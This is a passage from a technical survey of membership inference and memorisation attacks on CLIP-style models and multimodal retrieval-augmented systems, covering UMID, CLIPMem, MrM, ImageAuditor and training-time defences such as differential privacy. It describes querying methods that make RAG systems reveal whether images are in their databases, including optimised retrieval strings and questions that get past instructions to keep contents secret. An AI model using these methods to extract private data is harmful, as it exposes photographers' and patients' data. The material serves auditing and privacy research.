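*Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026; PII stands for personally identifiable information) proposes UMID, a test that uses only a name or description. An auditor might not want to submit a photo of someone's face because that would give an untrusted developer more of the disputed data. Regulators and outside auditors may also have no photos of the person, or no legal right to handle them.

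However, UMID requires gradients from the model, so in practice an auditor usually needs the model's weights. An auditor who has the weights could run the identity inference attack on a private computer without sending any photographs to the developer. UMID is therefore most useful to auditors who cannot obtain or hold photographs.

The auditor first computes the text embedding $v_t$ of the name. Starting from an image of random noise, the auditor repeatedly adjusts the pixels to bring the image's embedding closer to $v_t$. After $n$ such searches from different noise, there are $n$ final image embeddings $v^{(1)},\dots,v^{(n)}$, with mean $\bar v$. UMID computes two numbers from them:

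$$S=v_t\cdot\bar v,\qquad D^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v^{(i)}-\bar v\|^2$$

$S$ measures how well the results of the searches match the name, and $D^2$ measures how much those results differ from each other. Cheng and colleagues expect members to have a higher $S$ and a lower $D^2$, because training has linked the name to a particular kind of image.

The two numbers overlap in what they measure. If all embeddings have length 1, then $D^2=1-\|\bar v\|^2$, and $S$ cannot exceed $\|\bar v\|$, so

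$$D^2\le 1-S^2$$

If the searches reach an average similarity of 0.9, for example, $D^2$ is at most 0.19 whether or not the model trained on the name.

To judge whether the name's scores are unusual, the auditor runs the same searches on 100 strings of gibberish, which were almost certainly not in the training captions. *Gibberish is All You Need for Membership Inference Detection* (2024) had used such strings in the same way for models that match audio with text. The auditor trains four anomaly detectors on the gibberish scores. If at least three of them flag the name's scores as unusual, UMID classifies the person as a member.

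Cheng and colleagues tested UMID on CLIP models trained from scratch, again using CC3M with 100 added celebrities and 100 left out:

| Image encoder | Photographs per person in training | Accuracy | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 91.7% | 98.2% | about 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 90.3% | 98.4% | about 15% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 68.4% | 63.9% | about 26% |
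| ViT-B/32 | 75 | 69.5% | 63.7% | about 25% |

(The last column follows from the reported precision and recall, with equal numbers of members and non-members.)

The attack works much better on ResNets than on ViT-B/32, the type of encoder used in the LAION models that Hintersdorf and colleagues attacked. In a separate test with 10% members, Cheng and colleagues report that UMID found 90% of members with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At those rates, if only 100 of 10,000 people were members, UMID would flag 90 members and about 317 non-members.

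Oddly, people with 75 photographs were no easier to detect than people with one, whereas in the identity inference attack the same increase raised the share of members found from 25% to over 95%. Perhaps one pair, repeated in every training pass, is enough for the text encoder to learn a name. The two lists of names might also differ in some way unrelated to training. Training a second model on the 100 left-out celebrities would help to test this, since the scores of the two lists should swap if training caused the difference.

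Comparing names with gibberish is also a lenient test, because an ordinary name differs from gibberish even if the model never trained on that name. In a version of UMID that also uses a photograph kept on the auditor's own machine, replacing the gibberish with invented names such as "Karinix" lowered accuracy by less than two points. Ordinary-sounding invented names, like those on Hintersdorf and colleagues' list, would be a stricter test.

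Cheng and colleagues report that UMID beats the identity inference attack, but they gave that attack only three photographs per person. The attack found about 40% of members in their test, compared with over 95% when Hintersdorf and colleagues used 30 photographs. The reported speed is also implausible for four consumer graphics cards, because 100 searches of 1,000 steps each in 0.63 seconds would mean about 160,000 steps per second.

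### Recovering objects from a caption

A training picture can leave traces of its contents in a model even if it shows no named person. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) tested encoders trained on images alone by inferring a picture's foreground object from a crop of its background. *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) adapted this test to CLIP, using the caption in place of the background.

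Captions leave out most of what a picture shows. One photograph in the COCO collection has a caption about kitchen workers making dishes, but an automatic object detector finds 16 kinds of object in the photograph, including a soda can and a belt. Any good model would associate the caption with pots and aprons, but a model that also associated it with the less predictable objects might have memorised the photograph.

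To separate memory from ordinary association, Jayaraman and colleagues trained two CLIP models, A and B, on random sets of pairs that did not overlap. They took a caption from A's training set, embedded it with both models, and had each model retrieve the nearest images from a third, public collection. The object detector then listed what the retrieved images contained. Two numbers measure how well the lists match the original photograph:

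$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{objects in both}}{\text{objects in the retrieved images}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{objects in both}}{\text{objects in the original}}$$

As an invented example, suppose each model's retrieved images contain 20 kinds of object. A's images include 12 of the 16 kinds in the kitchen photograph, and B's include 8. A has a recall of 75% and a precision of 60%, compared with 50% and 40% for B. B never trained on the photograph, so its scores show how well a model can do from general knowledge alone.

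For the whole training set, the researchers computed the population precision gap, which is the share of pairs on which A had the higher precision minus the share on which B did. Because they assigned pairs to the models at random, this gap should be about zero if neither model memorises anything. They calculated a recall gap the same way.

With 10 million LAION pairs and 200 passes, the precision gap was 9.1 percentage points and the recall gap was 9.2. Both shrank as the training sets grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs. The gaps measure only how often A did better, not by how much.

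A few pairs showed much larger differences. Jayaraman and colleagues ranked the training pairs by how close each caption's embedding was to the nearest public image. For the top 10, the differences between A and B in precision and recall could exceed 0.3. They also ranked the pairs by how many objects A recovered correctly, which gave still larger differences. This ranking exaggerates memorisation because it selects pairs on which A happened to do well. Ranking the same pairs by B's correct predictions would show how large a difference luck alone can produce.

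The test also requires removing duplicates carefully. A copy of the training photograph in the public collection would make retrieval trivial and exaggerate memorisation, while a copy in B's training set would hide it. Errors by the object detector, which often labelled polar bears as jaguarundis (a kind of wild cat), matter less because they affect both models.

The déjà vu test lets developers and researchers measure memorisation. Outsiders can't run it because they have neither the training data nor a comparable second model. Training a single model on 50 million image-text pairs took about ten days on 256 graphics cards.

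### Which pairs CLIP memorises most

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, criticise the déjà vu test for depending on an object detector and for ignoring details such as the arrangement of objects. They propose a score called CLIPMem, which uses the embeddings directly. For a model $f$ and a pair with image $x$ and caption $y$, they first compute the alignment:

$$A(f,x,y)=\cos(x,y)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y'}\cos(x,y')-\operatorname*{mean}_{x'}\cos(x',y)$$

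The cosines are between $f$'s embeddings, and $x'$ and $y'$ are images and captions from test pairs outside the training data. CLIPMem is the difference in alignment between $f$ and a second model $g$ that did not train on the pair:

$$\text{CLIPMem}(x,y)=A(f,x,y)-A(g,x,y)$$

An easy pair has high alignment in both models, so its score is low. Training a new $g$ for every pair would take far too much compute, so Wang and colleagues trained two models on 70,000 COCO pairs each, 5,000 of them unique to that model, and scored the 5,000 that only $f$ was trained on.

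To test the effect of wrong captions, they shuffled the captions of 500 of those pairs. The average score was 0.586 for the shuffled pairs and 0.440 for the rest. Among the ordinary COCO pairs, those with vague or wrong captions also scored highest, followed by those with unusual pictures. One of the ten most memorised pairs had the caption "I am unable to see an image above".

CLIP's loss helps to explain this. As shown earlier, the gradient from a pair shrinks once the photograph is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions. The model's general knowledge brings an accurately captioned photograph close to that point, whether or not the model trains on it. That knowledge helps little when the caption is wrong, so the gradient stays large and the model has to learn the pairing individually.

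The scores are less informative about how much a model memorises, because Wang and colleagues divide them by the range of scores in each dataset. A model trained for one pass on about 7 million Flickr pairs scored 0.425 on average, almost the same as the 0.438 for 100 passes on COCO. One pass probably causes much less memorisation than 100, and the rescaling may hide the difference. The scores still suggest which Flickr pairs the model memorised most, and these again had imprecise captions, such as "Day Four set here".

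Wang and colleagues also conclude that the text encoder memorises more than the image encoder. They measured how much each encoder's embeddings varied when its input changed, and found average memorisation scores of 0.209 for text and 0.168 for images. But they varied the images by cropping them and the texts by switching between five human captions, so the scores are not directly comparable. The paper also gives 0.209 as the *image* encoder's score in another comparison.

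In the other comparison, CLIP and the image-only encoder DINO shared 47 of the 500 images that each memorised most. Two random lists of 500 from the 5,000 candidates would share about 50, so knowing which images one encoder memorised did not help predict which the other did. This could be because the captions change which images CLIP memorises, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or because the scores are noisy.

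### Strong individual traces behind a small average gap

The similarity threshold performed near chance on Gomez's model trained on 400 million pairs. This could be because every pair leaves a tiny trace in the model, or because most pairs leave none and a few leave a large one.

A hypothetical example shows how hard it can be to detect a few strongly memorized pairs. Suppose similarities are normally distributed, and 1% of both members and non-members have poor captions that put their starting similarity two standard deviations below average. Training raises the similarity of the poorly captioned *members* by three standard deviations and leaves all other members unchanged.

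| | Average gap | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member gains a little (invented) | 0.039σ | 0.511 | 1.11% |
| 1% of members gain 3σ (invented) | 0.030σ | 0.507 | 1.09% |
| Gomez's model | 0.039σ | 0.511 | 1.07% |

Both invented cases are close to the measured results. In the second, the memorised pairs end up only one standard deviation above average, so a strict threshold misses most of them, even though their similarity would have been far lower without training. CLIPMem would find them because it compares the same pair in two models.

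The measurements on Gomez's model therefore cannot show how memorisation is spread across pairs. The déjà vu results suggest that it is uneven, but they come from training sets of at most 50 million pairs. Similarity filters like the one Gomez used probably remove many of the worst captions, and with them many of the pairs a model would otherwise memorise most. Training two models on roughly 400 million pairs, one with and one without the same few thousand pairs, would measure the spread directly.

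As in face models, named people can be easier to detect because they appear repeatedly in the training data and an attack can pool several photographs of them. If 40 captions name the same person, all 40 image-caption pairs strengthen the link between that name and face, even if each pair leaves only a faint trace. Gomez's benchmark could not have detected such links because its faces were blurred.

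## Detecting whether an image is in the searched database

In attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, a member is an image in the searched database, whether or not any model trained on it. An ordinary image search displays its results, so a photographer can check for a portrait by searching for it. With a RAG system, the photographer often has to infer from the generated text or picture whether the system retrieved the portrait.

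The attacker's query must therefore make the system retrieve the image if the database contains it, and the resulting answer must differ from the one the system would give without the image. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two requirements for text documents.

Zhang and colleagues express the two tasks in a formula. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the query retrieves an image that is in the database. The attack's scores then have the distributions

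$$F_{\text{member}}=\rho\,F_{\text{hit}}+(1-\rho)\,F_{\text{miss}},\qquad F_{\text{non-member}}=F_{\text{miss}}$$

where "hit" means that the system retrieved the image and "miss" that it did not. A non-member always misses. If $A$ is the AUC that the attack would have if it retrieved every member, it follows that

$$\text{AUC}=\rho A+\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

An attack that retrieves only a third of the members cannot have an AUC above 0.67, even if it recognises every image it retrieves.

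The two tasks can conflict. Submitting the complete portrait makes retrieval almost certain, but it also gives the generator the portrait directly, so an accurate description doesn't show that the portrait was in the database. In *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2024) solved this problem for text by hiding words in a document and asking the system to fill them in. The remaining text was enough to retrieve the original, and the system restored about 90% of the hidden words for documents in the database and 20% for those outside it.

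### How MrM hides objects

*MrM* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025; published by the AAAI conference in March 2026) applies this idea to images. Masking can also test whether a model trained on an image, but MrM relies on the system finding the missing content in the database's copy. One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a horse and a bench.

The attacker first runs SAM2, a model that outlines the objects in an image, and then makes one copy of the image for each object, with that object blacked out. Objects suit the attack because they often fill only a small part of an image and are easy to name in one word.

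Some hidden objects are easy to guess. If a rider sits in mid-air above a black patch, any good model will answer "horse". The attacker therefore runs each masked copy through a proxy, a vision-language model on the attacker's own computer, and reads the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. MrM gives priority to masks for which the proxy assigns the right word a low probability and no other word is clearly more likely than the rest.

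The attacker then sends the chosen copies to the RAG system, with instructions to look at the same position in the reference images and answer with only a word or phrase. If the database contains the photograph, the masked copy should retrieve it, and the generator can see the horse in the original. Otherwise the generator has to guess what was masked.

The attacker repeats each query until the system names the hidden object, and adds up the number of tries over all $K$ masks. Call this total $S$. If the chance of a right answer is $p_t$ on each try for a member, and the tries are independent, $S$ has mean $K/p_t$ and variance $K(1-p_t)/p_t^2$. The attacker computes

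$$z=\frac{S-K/p_t}{\sqrt{K(1-p_t)/p_t^2}},\qquad p\text{-value}=1-\Phi(z)$$

and calls the photograph a non-member if the p-value is below 0.05. The attacker needs a value for $p_t$, for example from a trial on a RAG system with known contents.

Suppose that $p_t$ is 0.8 and the attacker hides the horse and the bench. The mean of $S$ is then 2.5 and its standard deviation 0.79. The numbers of tries below are invented:

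| Photograph | Tries for the horse | Tries for the bench | Total | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the database | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.26 | member |
| Not in the database | 4 | 5 | 9 | below 0.001 | non-member |

The test assumes that the photograph is a member and rejects this only if the system needs too many tries. The 5% level is therefore meant to limit how many members the test misses, and does not limit how many non-members it wrongly calls members. That number depends on how well the generator guesses. In this example, the test calls about 10% of non-members members if the generator guesses a hidden object correctly 20% of the time, and 35% if it guesses correctly 40% of the time. An auditor should instead set the threshold using images known not to be in the database.

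The formula also relies on a normal approximation that needs many masks. With only two masks, the test would miss about 10% of members, twice the intended rate. Repeated tries may not be independent either, because a generator can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Why a larger mask is not always better

Yang and colleagues tested MrM on eight commercial vision-language models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2. They connected each model to a database of 5,000 photographs from either Flickr or MSCOCO, then tested 500 images that were in the database and 500 that were not. The systems were instructed not to reveal the database's contents.

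For comparison, the researchers asked the systems directly whether the picture was among the references. They also hid a fixed share of the picture, starting from the left edge, and measured how well the systems described the missing part.

| Attack | Flickr: AUC | Flickr: TPR at 5% FPR | MSCOCO: AUC | MSCOCO: TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.59 | 18% | 0.61 | 19% |
| A quarter hidden | 0.66 | 16% | 0.55 | 6% |
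| Half hidden | 0.68 | 19% | 0.60 | 8% |
| Three quarters hidden | 0.54 | 13% | 0.57 | 11% |
| MrM | 0.83 | 67% | 0.80 | 40% |

(Averages over the eight models.)

Hiding more of a picture gives the generator less to guess from, so a correct answer is better evidence of membership. But it also removes detail the retriever uses to find the original, so in the formula above, $A$ rises and $\rho$ falls. On both datasets, hiding half of the picture gave a higher AUC than hiding a quarter or three quarters, which fits this trade-off.

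Hiding half of an image can still leave too much visible. When the researchers hid half of the horse photograph and left the original out of the database, the system described the scene so well that the half-masking attack wrongly classified the photograph as a member. MrM hid only the horse and the bench, and classified the photograph correctly whether or not it was in the database.

The attack's strength depends on which object is masked as well as on the size of the mask. When Yang and colleagues replaced the object masks with random rectangles of similar area, the attack became weaker. It also became weaker when they stopped using the proxy to choose the masks.

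MrM's error rates are still too high to support an accusation based on one photograph. If 100 of 10,000 candidate photographs were in the database, MrM would flag 67 of them and 495 non-members at its average Flickr error rates. At its average MSCOCO rates, it would flag 40 members with the same number of false alarms. The share of members found on MSCOCO ranged from 21% with GPT-4o-mini to 57% with Gemini 2.

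Pooling the results for ten photographs raised the AUC close to 1 in most cases. Averaging ten independent scores would raise an AUC of 0.83 to about the same level. Pooling helps a photographer whose whole portfolio is either in the database or not, but the signal would be weaker if the database held only some of the pictures.

### ImageAuditor's text-only queries

Some RAG systems accept only text, so the tester cannot submit the image. A caption is a poor substitute because many pictures can fit the same description. When Zhang and colleagues used a good caption as the whole query, the system retrieved the matching image only 33% to 53% of the time. Their attack, ImageAuditor, therefore adds a second piece of text solely to improve retrieval.

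This retrieval text is a string of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that need not make sense to a reader. The attacker looks for tokens that bring the embedding of the whole query $q$ close to that of the tested image $I$, and keep it away from 32 unrelated images $\mathcal S$. The quantity to maximise is

$$f(q)=\cos\big(E(q),E(I)\big)-\frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{J\in\mathcal S}\cos\big(E(q),E(J)\big)$$

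where $E$ is the embedding model and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the unrelated images.

The search begins with every token equally likely at each of the eight positions. In each round, the attacker samples a batch of random strings, scores them with $f$ and keeps the best fifth. Tokens common in those strings become more likely in the next round. The search takes 20 rounds when the target system generates images and 80 when it answers questions. It runs on the attacker's own copy of the embedding model, so the target system receives only the finished queries.

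Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this search comes close to the best possible string. The proof assumes that each token adds a fixed amount to the score, which is only roughly true of cosine similarity. It also analyses an exact update over all possible strings, whereas the real search learns from a limited batch and may never try the best tokens. The measured retrieval rates of 90% to 96% are better evidence that the method works.

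The other part of the query, the extraction text, must elicit output that reveals whether the tested image is in the database. For a system that generates pictures, this text is a detailed caption of the tested image, because such generators tend to copy a reference image that matches the caption. The attacker then measures the similarity between the generated picture and the tested one. The system produced near copies of a painting of a Venetian palace that was in the database, with similarities of about 0.85. When the tested image was a garden scene missing from the database, the generated pictures showed the right subject in a different composition, and the similarities were 0.67 to 0.71.

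For a system that answers questions, the attacker uses the extraction text to request a separate description of each retrieved image. The attacker then compares each one with a description of the tested image and keeps the highest similarity.

ImageAuditor pairs each of two extraction texts with two retrieval texts, which gives four queries. K-means clustering divides the four scores into a high group and a low group, and the attack combines only the high ones. Suppose the palace scores 0.85, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.60, with the last query failing to retrieve it. The plain average is 0.79, while the high group averages 0.85. This also removes the lowest scores for non-members, so the auditor has to calibrate the threshold on scores processed the same way.

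### ImageAuditor's results

The main test used a database of 259,057 images from six collections. For each query, the system used a large CLIP model to retrieve one image and passed it to SDXL, an open image generator. The values in the last column of the table come from applying the formula for $\rho$ and $A$ to the published figures. These values are approximate because the formula describes a single query.

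| Collection | Query | Members retrieved | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | AUC if every member were retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | Caption only | 53% | 0.72 | 37% | 0.92 |
| MSCOCO | ImageAuditor | 96% | 0.91 | 55% | 0.93 |
| WikiArt | Caption only | 33% | 0.63 | 31% | 0.89 |
| WikiArt | ImageAuditor | 93% | 0.87 | 49% | 0.90 |
| Stanford Dogs | Caption only | 40% | 0.66 | 29% | 0.90 |
| Stanford Dogs | ImageAuditor | 90% | 0.90 | 65% | 0.94 |

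Nearly all of the gain in AUC comes from better retrieval. Once the system has retrieved the image, a caption alone reveals almost as much as the full attack does. The remaining errors come mostly from the generator's output. On MSCOCO, the system retrieved 96% of members, but the attack recognised only 55% at a 5% false-positive rate.

For question answering, the system retrieved two images per query. The AUC was 0.85 on a database of 58,075 pictures from a question-answering benchmark, and 0.82 on 118,287 MSCOCO photographs. The AUC also stayed above 0.80 with three other image generators, and a single query did nearly as well as four. But when the attacker had to use a different embedding model from the target's, the AUC fell to around 0.75.

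The WikiArt test may be easier than a real case. Zhang and colleagues divided the paintings by artist, so the database held no other works by the painter of a non-member image. A painter who checks a canvas that isn't in the database may be more likely to get a false alarm if the database holds several similar ones.

### Asking whether a second copy is present

Al-Lawati and Wang (2026), in *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, use a much simpler attack. They submit the whole image and ask the system whether any retrieved picture looks the same, either in its original form or altered. The system must answer yes or no.

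Submitting the whole image does not invalidate this test, because the question is whether the retrieved images include a second copy. Even if the generator recognises the image from its training, it may find no match among the retrieved images.

Their system used CLIP to find the 20 nearest images, and a second model, called a reranker, to choose the five most similar to the query. The retrieved images came before the user's image in the generator's input, and the attack was much weaker in the opposite order. The databases held between about 630 and 2,500 images. Half of the test images were members, and the results were:

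| Test images | Qwen2.5-VL: members found / non-members flagged | Cosmos-Reason1 | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pictures (Conceptual Captions) | 90% / 0.1% | 98% / 0% | 99.7% / 2% |
| Radiology images (ROCOv2) | 81% / 0% | 91% / 0.3% | 82% / 0.7% |
| Pokémon drawings | 99.8% / 1.2% | 100% / 3.5% | 100% / 20% |
| Several views of the same objects (MRAG-Bench) | 94% / 0.8% | 99% / 2% | 99.5% / 22% |

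(The shares of non-members follow from the reported precision and recall.)

The best of these results are strong enough to be useful to an auditor. If 100 of 10,000 web pictures were in the database, the attack on Qwen2.5-VL would flag about 90 members and 9 non-members. In the worst case, at InternVL3.5's rates on MRAG-Bench, the attack would flag nearly all the members and more than 2,100 non-members. MRAG-Bench contains many pictures of the same object, which the model apparently confused with copies of one picture.

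The high scores are surprising because the direct question did badly in Yang and colleagues' tests. One reason may be that their systems were told to keep the database's contents secret, while Al-Lawati and Wang's main tests had no such instruction. However, Al-Lawati and Wang report that a similar instruction did not make their models refuse. The wording may also matter, since Al-Lawati and Wang ask for a visual comparison and do not mention a database. Running both questions on the same systems would separate the two explanations.

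A database may hold an altered version of the picture. Al-Lawati and Wang altered the database images in six ways, including cropping, blurring and adding noise, and the attack mostly still worked. Rotating or flipping the images weakened it most. On Pokémon drawings altered this way, CLIP still retrieved the right image 92% of the time, but the generator, Qwen2.5-VL, recognised only 45% of the members. Most of the misses were therefore failures to match the two pictures after the right one had been retrieved.

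The attack needs a capable generator. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which almost always answered no, it found only 0.2% to 18.5% of members. With the newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, it found 90% to 100% of members and wrongly flagged at most about 2% of non-members.

Al-Lawati and Wang also asked the systems for the caption stored with a member image. The best model returned it word for word for 84% of the web pictures and 45% of the radiology images. For this task the reranker compared images with captions, and it often dropped the right radiology image from the final five. The system could then return the caption of another scan, so a user who submitted one patient's scan might receive another patient's diagnosis. In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the images themselves, recovering up to 611 distinct radiology images with 2,500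 queries.

### Comparing the three attacks

| | MrM | ImageAuditor | Al-Lawati and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker submits | Masked image and a question | Text only | Whole image and a question |
| What the attacker needs | The image, an object detector, a proxy model and an estimate of $p_t$ | The image, a captioning model and preferably the target's embedding model | The image |
| Queries per image | Varies, since each mask needs one or more tries | 4 | 1 |
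| Retriever in the main tests | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-H/14 for pictures, ViT-L/14 for answers | CLIP with a reranker |
| Images in the database | About 5,000 | 58,075 to 259,057 | About 630 to 2,500 |
| Control for what the generator already knows | Avoids objects that the proxy can guess | Compares scores with those of non-members | Asks about a second copy |

Al-Lawati and Wang's attack is the first choice for a system that accepts images and answers questions about them, because it needs one query and no preparation. MrM is an alternative if the system refuses to compare images, although its question also mentions the reference images, so a filter might detect it. ImageAuditor is the only one of the three that works through text alone. It was also tested on the largest databases, which matters because a larger database is likely to contain more similar images.

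The controls for prior knowledge differ in strength. Naseh and colleagues found that a language model could often answer questions about a document without retrieving it, and an image generator may likewise have learned a famous picture in training. MrM's proxy helps only if it predicts hidden objects about as well as the target model does. A large commercial model may recognise a photograph that a 7-billion-parameter proxy does not, and then name the hidden horse without the database. ImageAuditor's comparison with non-members measures the attack's average error rate, but a widely copied painting could still score unusually high because the generator learned it in training.

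Switching retrieval off would be a more direct control. *SMA* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an auditor who can do this. The auditor alters the input many times and estimates how strongly each word affects the answer, with retrieval on and off. A large difference between the two suggests that the answer came from the database. In the paper's image tests, the AUC was 0.82 on Qwen2.5-VL but only 0.49 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those tests also used VL-MIA, whose members and non-members are easy to tell apart without querying a model.

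Outsiders can rarely switch off retrieval, but many RAG systems use a commercial generator that anyone can query separately. An auditor who knows which generator a system uses could send it the same masked photograph without the database. If the generator still identifies the horse, a correct answer from the full system is not evidence that the photograph is in the database, and the auditor would need a different mask. This check would not detect a near-duplicate in the database, such as the next frame from the same shoot, which could reveal the horse even if the photograph itself is not there.

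## Defences applied during training

A developer can try to stop a model from memorising its training images. Some methods, such as shorter training or random changes to the images, only make memorisation less likely. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what any attack can learn about a training item or, in a stronger form, about everything one person contributed. These methods protect the training set but do not hide whether an image is in a searched database.

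### Stopping early

EncoderMI tracked the similarity between embeddings of altered copies of an image while an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. With more passes over the training data, the average similarity rose for members and fell for non-members. Stopping earlier made the attack less accurate, but a classifier trained on the embeddings also made more mistakes. Longer training also increased leakage in the masked image models and face models described earlier.

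Early stopping may protect less than the test suggests. The attack's shadow encoders trained for 1,600 epochs by default, and EncoderMI does not mention shortening this to match the target. An attacker who guessed when the target's training stopped, and stopped the shadow encoder at the same point, might regain some of the lost accuracy.

### Regularisation and augmentation

L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. A model often needs large weights to fit individual items closely, so the penalty should push it towards patterns that many items share. Augmentation alters the images during training, so the model seldom trains on exactly the same picture twice. Ko and colleagues tested both defences on CLIP models they trained on CC12M, using rotation, shifting and flipping as the augmentations. They measured each model's usefulness by its zero-shot accuracy on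 ImageNet, which is how often the model, without further training, picks the caption that correctly names the object in a photograph.

| Model | Defence | Weakly supervised attack: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | None | 0.775 | 30.2% | 21.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | L2 regularisation | 0.746 | 27.5% | 16.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | Augmentation | 0.753 | 25.8% | 22.9% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.884 | 45.9% | 31.0% |
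| ResNet-50 | L2 regularisation | 0.792 | 34.5% | 13.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Augmentation | 0.876 | 43.2% | 32.2% |

In experiments by Ko and colleagues, L2 regularisation weakened the attack, but the ResNet-50 lost more than half its accuracy and the attack still found about a third of the members. The model may also have leaked less simply because it had learned less, so a fairer comparison would be with an ordinary model that stopped training at the same accuracy. Ko and colleagues could not use a stronger penalty because the training loss failed to converge.

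Augmentation is the better choice here because it slightly improved both models, but it gave little protection and can even help an attacker. EncoderMI works better when the target encoder was trained with the same alterations the attacker uses. Ko and colleagues' attacks compare an image with its caption, and a model that has rarely trained on the unaltered image fits that pair less closely. Adding rotation to the training could therefore weaken attacks like Ko and colleagues' while strengthening attacks like EncoderMI.

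It is also unclear how much of the change in these figures reflects membership, since the members and non-members again came from different collections. On the ViT-B/32, augmentation lowered the AUC from 0.775 to 0.753. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap between members and non-members shrank by about a tenth. Augmentation may have removed a tenth of the memorisation. But if memorisation caused only a tenth of the gap to begin with, augmentation may have removed all of it, and the remaining 0.753 would reflect only the difference between collections. It is also possible that the model memorises as much as before, but its embeddings carry less information about an image's source. This last explanation is especially plausible for the regularised ResNet-50, whose embeddings had become much less useful for describing images in general.

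Ko and colleagues trained these six models themselves, so they could have held out a random part of CC12M to use as non-members. Gomez's results suggest that a CLIP model trained on 12 million pairs leaks enough for such a test to be informative.

### Noise on a finished model

Ko and colleagues also added Gaussian noise, but not during training. Changing CLIP's training was too expensive, so they took models that had already finished training and added noise to the embeddings they output. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 barely affected the attacks. At 0.5, every attack fell to about chance:

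| Model | AUC, no noise | AUC, noise of 0.5 | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, noise of 0.5 | Accuracy, noise of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION | 0.925 | 0.480 | 60.2% | 40.6% | 12.0% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 0.935 | 0.489 | 67.1% | 50.1% | 17.1% |
| ResNet-50, CC12M | 0.806 | 0.494 | 35.9% | 28.7% | 15.3% |
| ResNet-101, CC12M | 0.833 | 0.496 | 22.7% | 22.2% | 20.9% |

(The AUCs are for the weakly supervised attack.)

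Three of the models lost a good deal of accuracy at 0.5. The ResNet-101's accuracy barely fell, but its loss on held-out image–caption pairs rose from 2.1 to 865, so it could hardly have matched images with captions any more.

The accuracies are hard to reconcile with noise of this size. CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1, while noise of 0.5 in each of 512 positions has a length of about 11, which should bring ImageNet accuracy close to zero. The accuracy test may have added the noise before scaling, when the vectors are longer, and the attack test may have added it afterwards. In that case, no single level of noise both stopped the attacks and left the ViT-B/32 with 40.6% accuracy.

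### Removing duplicates, names and faces

Developers can also remove duplicate images from the training data. With 32 passes through the data, a picture that appears ten times contributes to 320 updates, and removing the duplicates reduces this to 32. But Hintersdorf and colleagues' experiments with single photographs showed that even one copy can be enough for detection. Removing duplicates also leaves different photographs of the same person, which make that person easier to detect.

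Replacing names with general terms, as in CC3M, removes the label that an identity inference attack targets, but the model could still memorise the picture. Blurring faces also removes facial detail from the picture, but it is useless for a face matcher, which has to learn from faces.

Correcting or removing wrong and vague captions, which CLIP tends to memorise most strongly, should also reduce the worst cases of memorisation. Giving an image several different captions might weaken its link to any one wording, but would not necessarily help against an attack that compares altered copies of the image and uses no caption.

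Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, relied mainly on differential privacy for protection. They also prepared their 233 million LAION pairs for training by removing near-duplicates and blurring faces, but did not test how either step affected membership attacks.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares training with a certain item and training without it. Training is random, so each version could produce many different models. Let $M$ be the training program, and let $D'$ and $D$ be two training sets that differ in one item. The program is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets and every set $S$ of possible models,

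$$\Pr[M(D')\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S]+\delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the item hardly changes which models training is likely to produce. The second number, $\delta$, is a small extra allowance, which Sander and colleagues set to one divided by the number of training pairs.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose that $D'$ contains a certain portrait and $D$ does not, and let $S$ be the set of models for which an attacker would call the portrait a member. The left-hand probability is then the attack's true-positive rate for the portrait, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate:

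$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

This inequality holds for every attack, including future ones, even if the attacker knows all the other training items. Its false-positive rate is for a single image, which is the rate that Zhang, Das and colleagues say a photographer would need in court. When averaged over many images, the inequality also applies to the rates in an ordinary benchmark.

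| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.0016% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0027% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.0074% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.055% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 3.0% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 22% |

(These figures assume that δ is negligible.)

With $\varepsilon=1$, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate on 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are members, would flag 99 non-members and at most about 3 members. With $\varepsilon=8$, the guarantee barely limits an attack at that false-positive rate, because it allows a true-positive rate up to $e^8$, or about 2,981, times as high. It still rules out an attack that identifies many members with near certainty, since at a false-positive rate of 0.001% no attack could find more than 3% of members.

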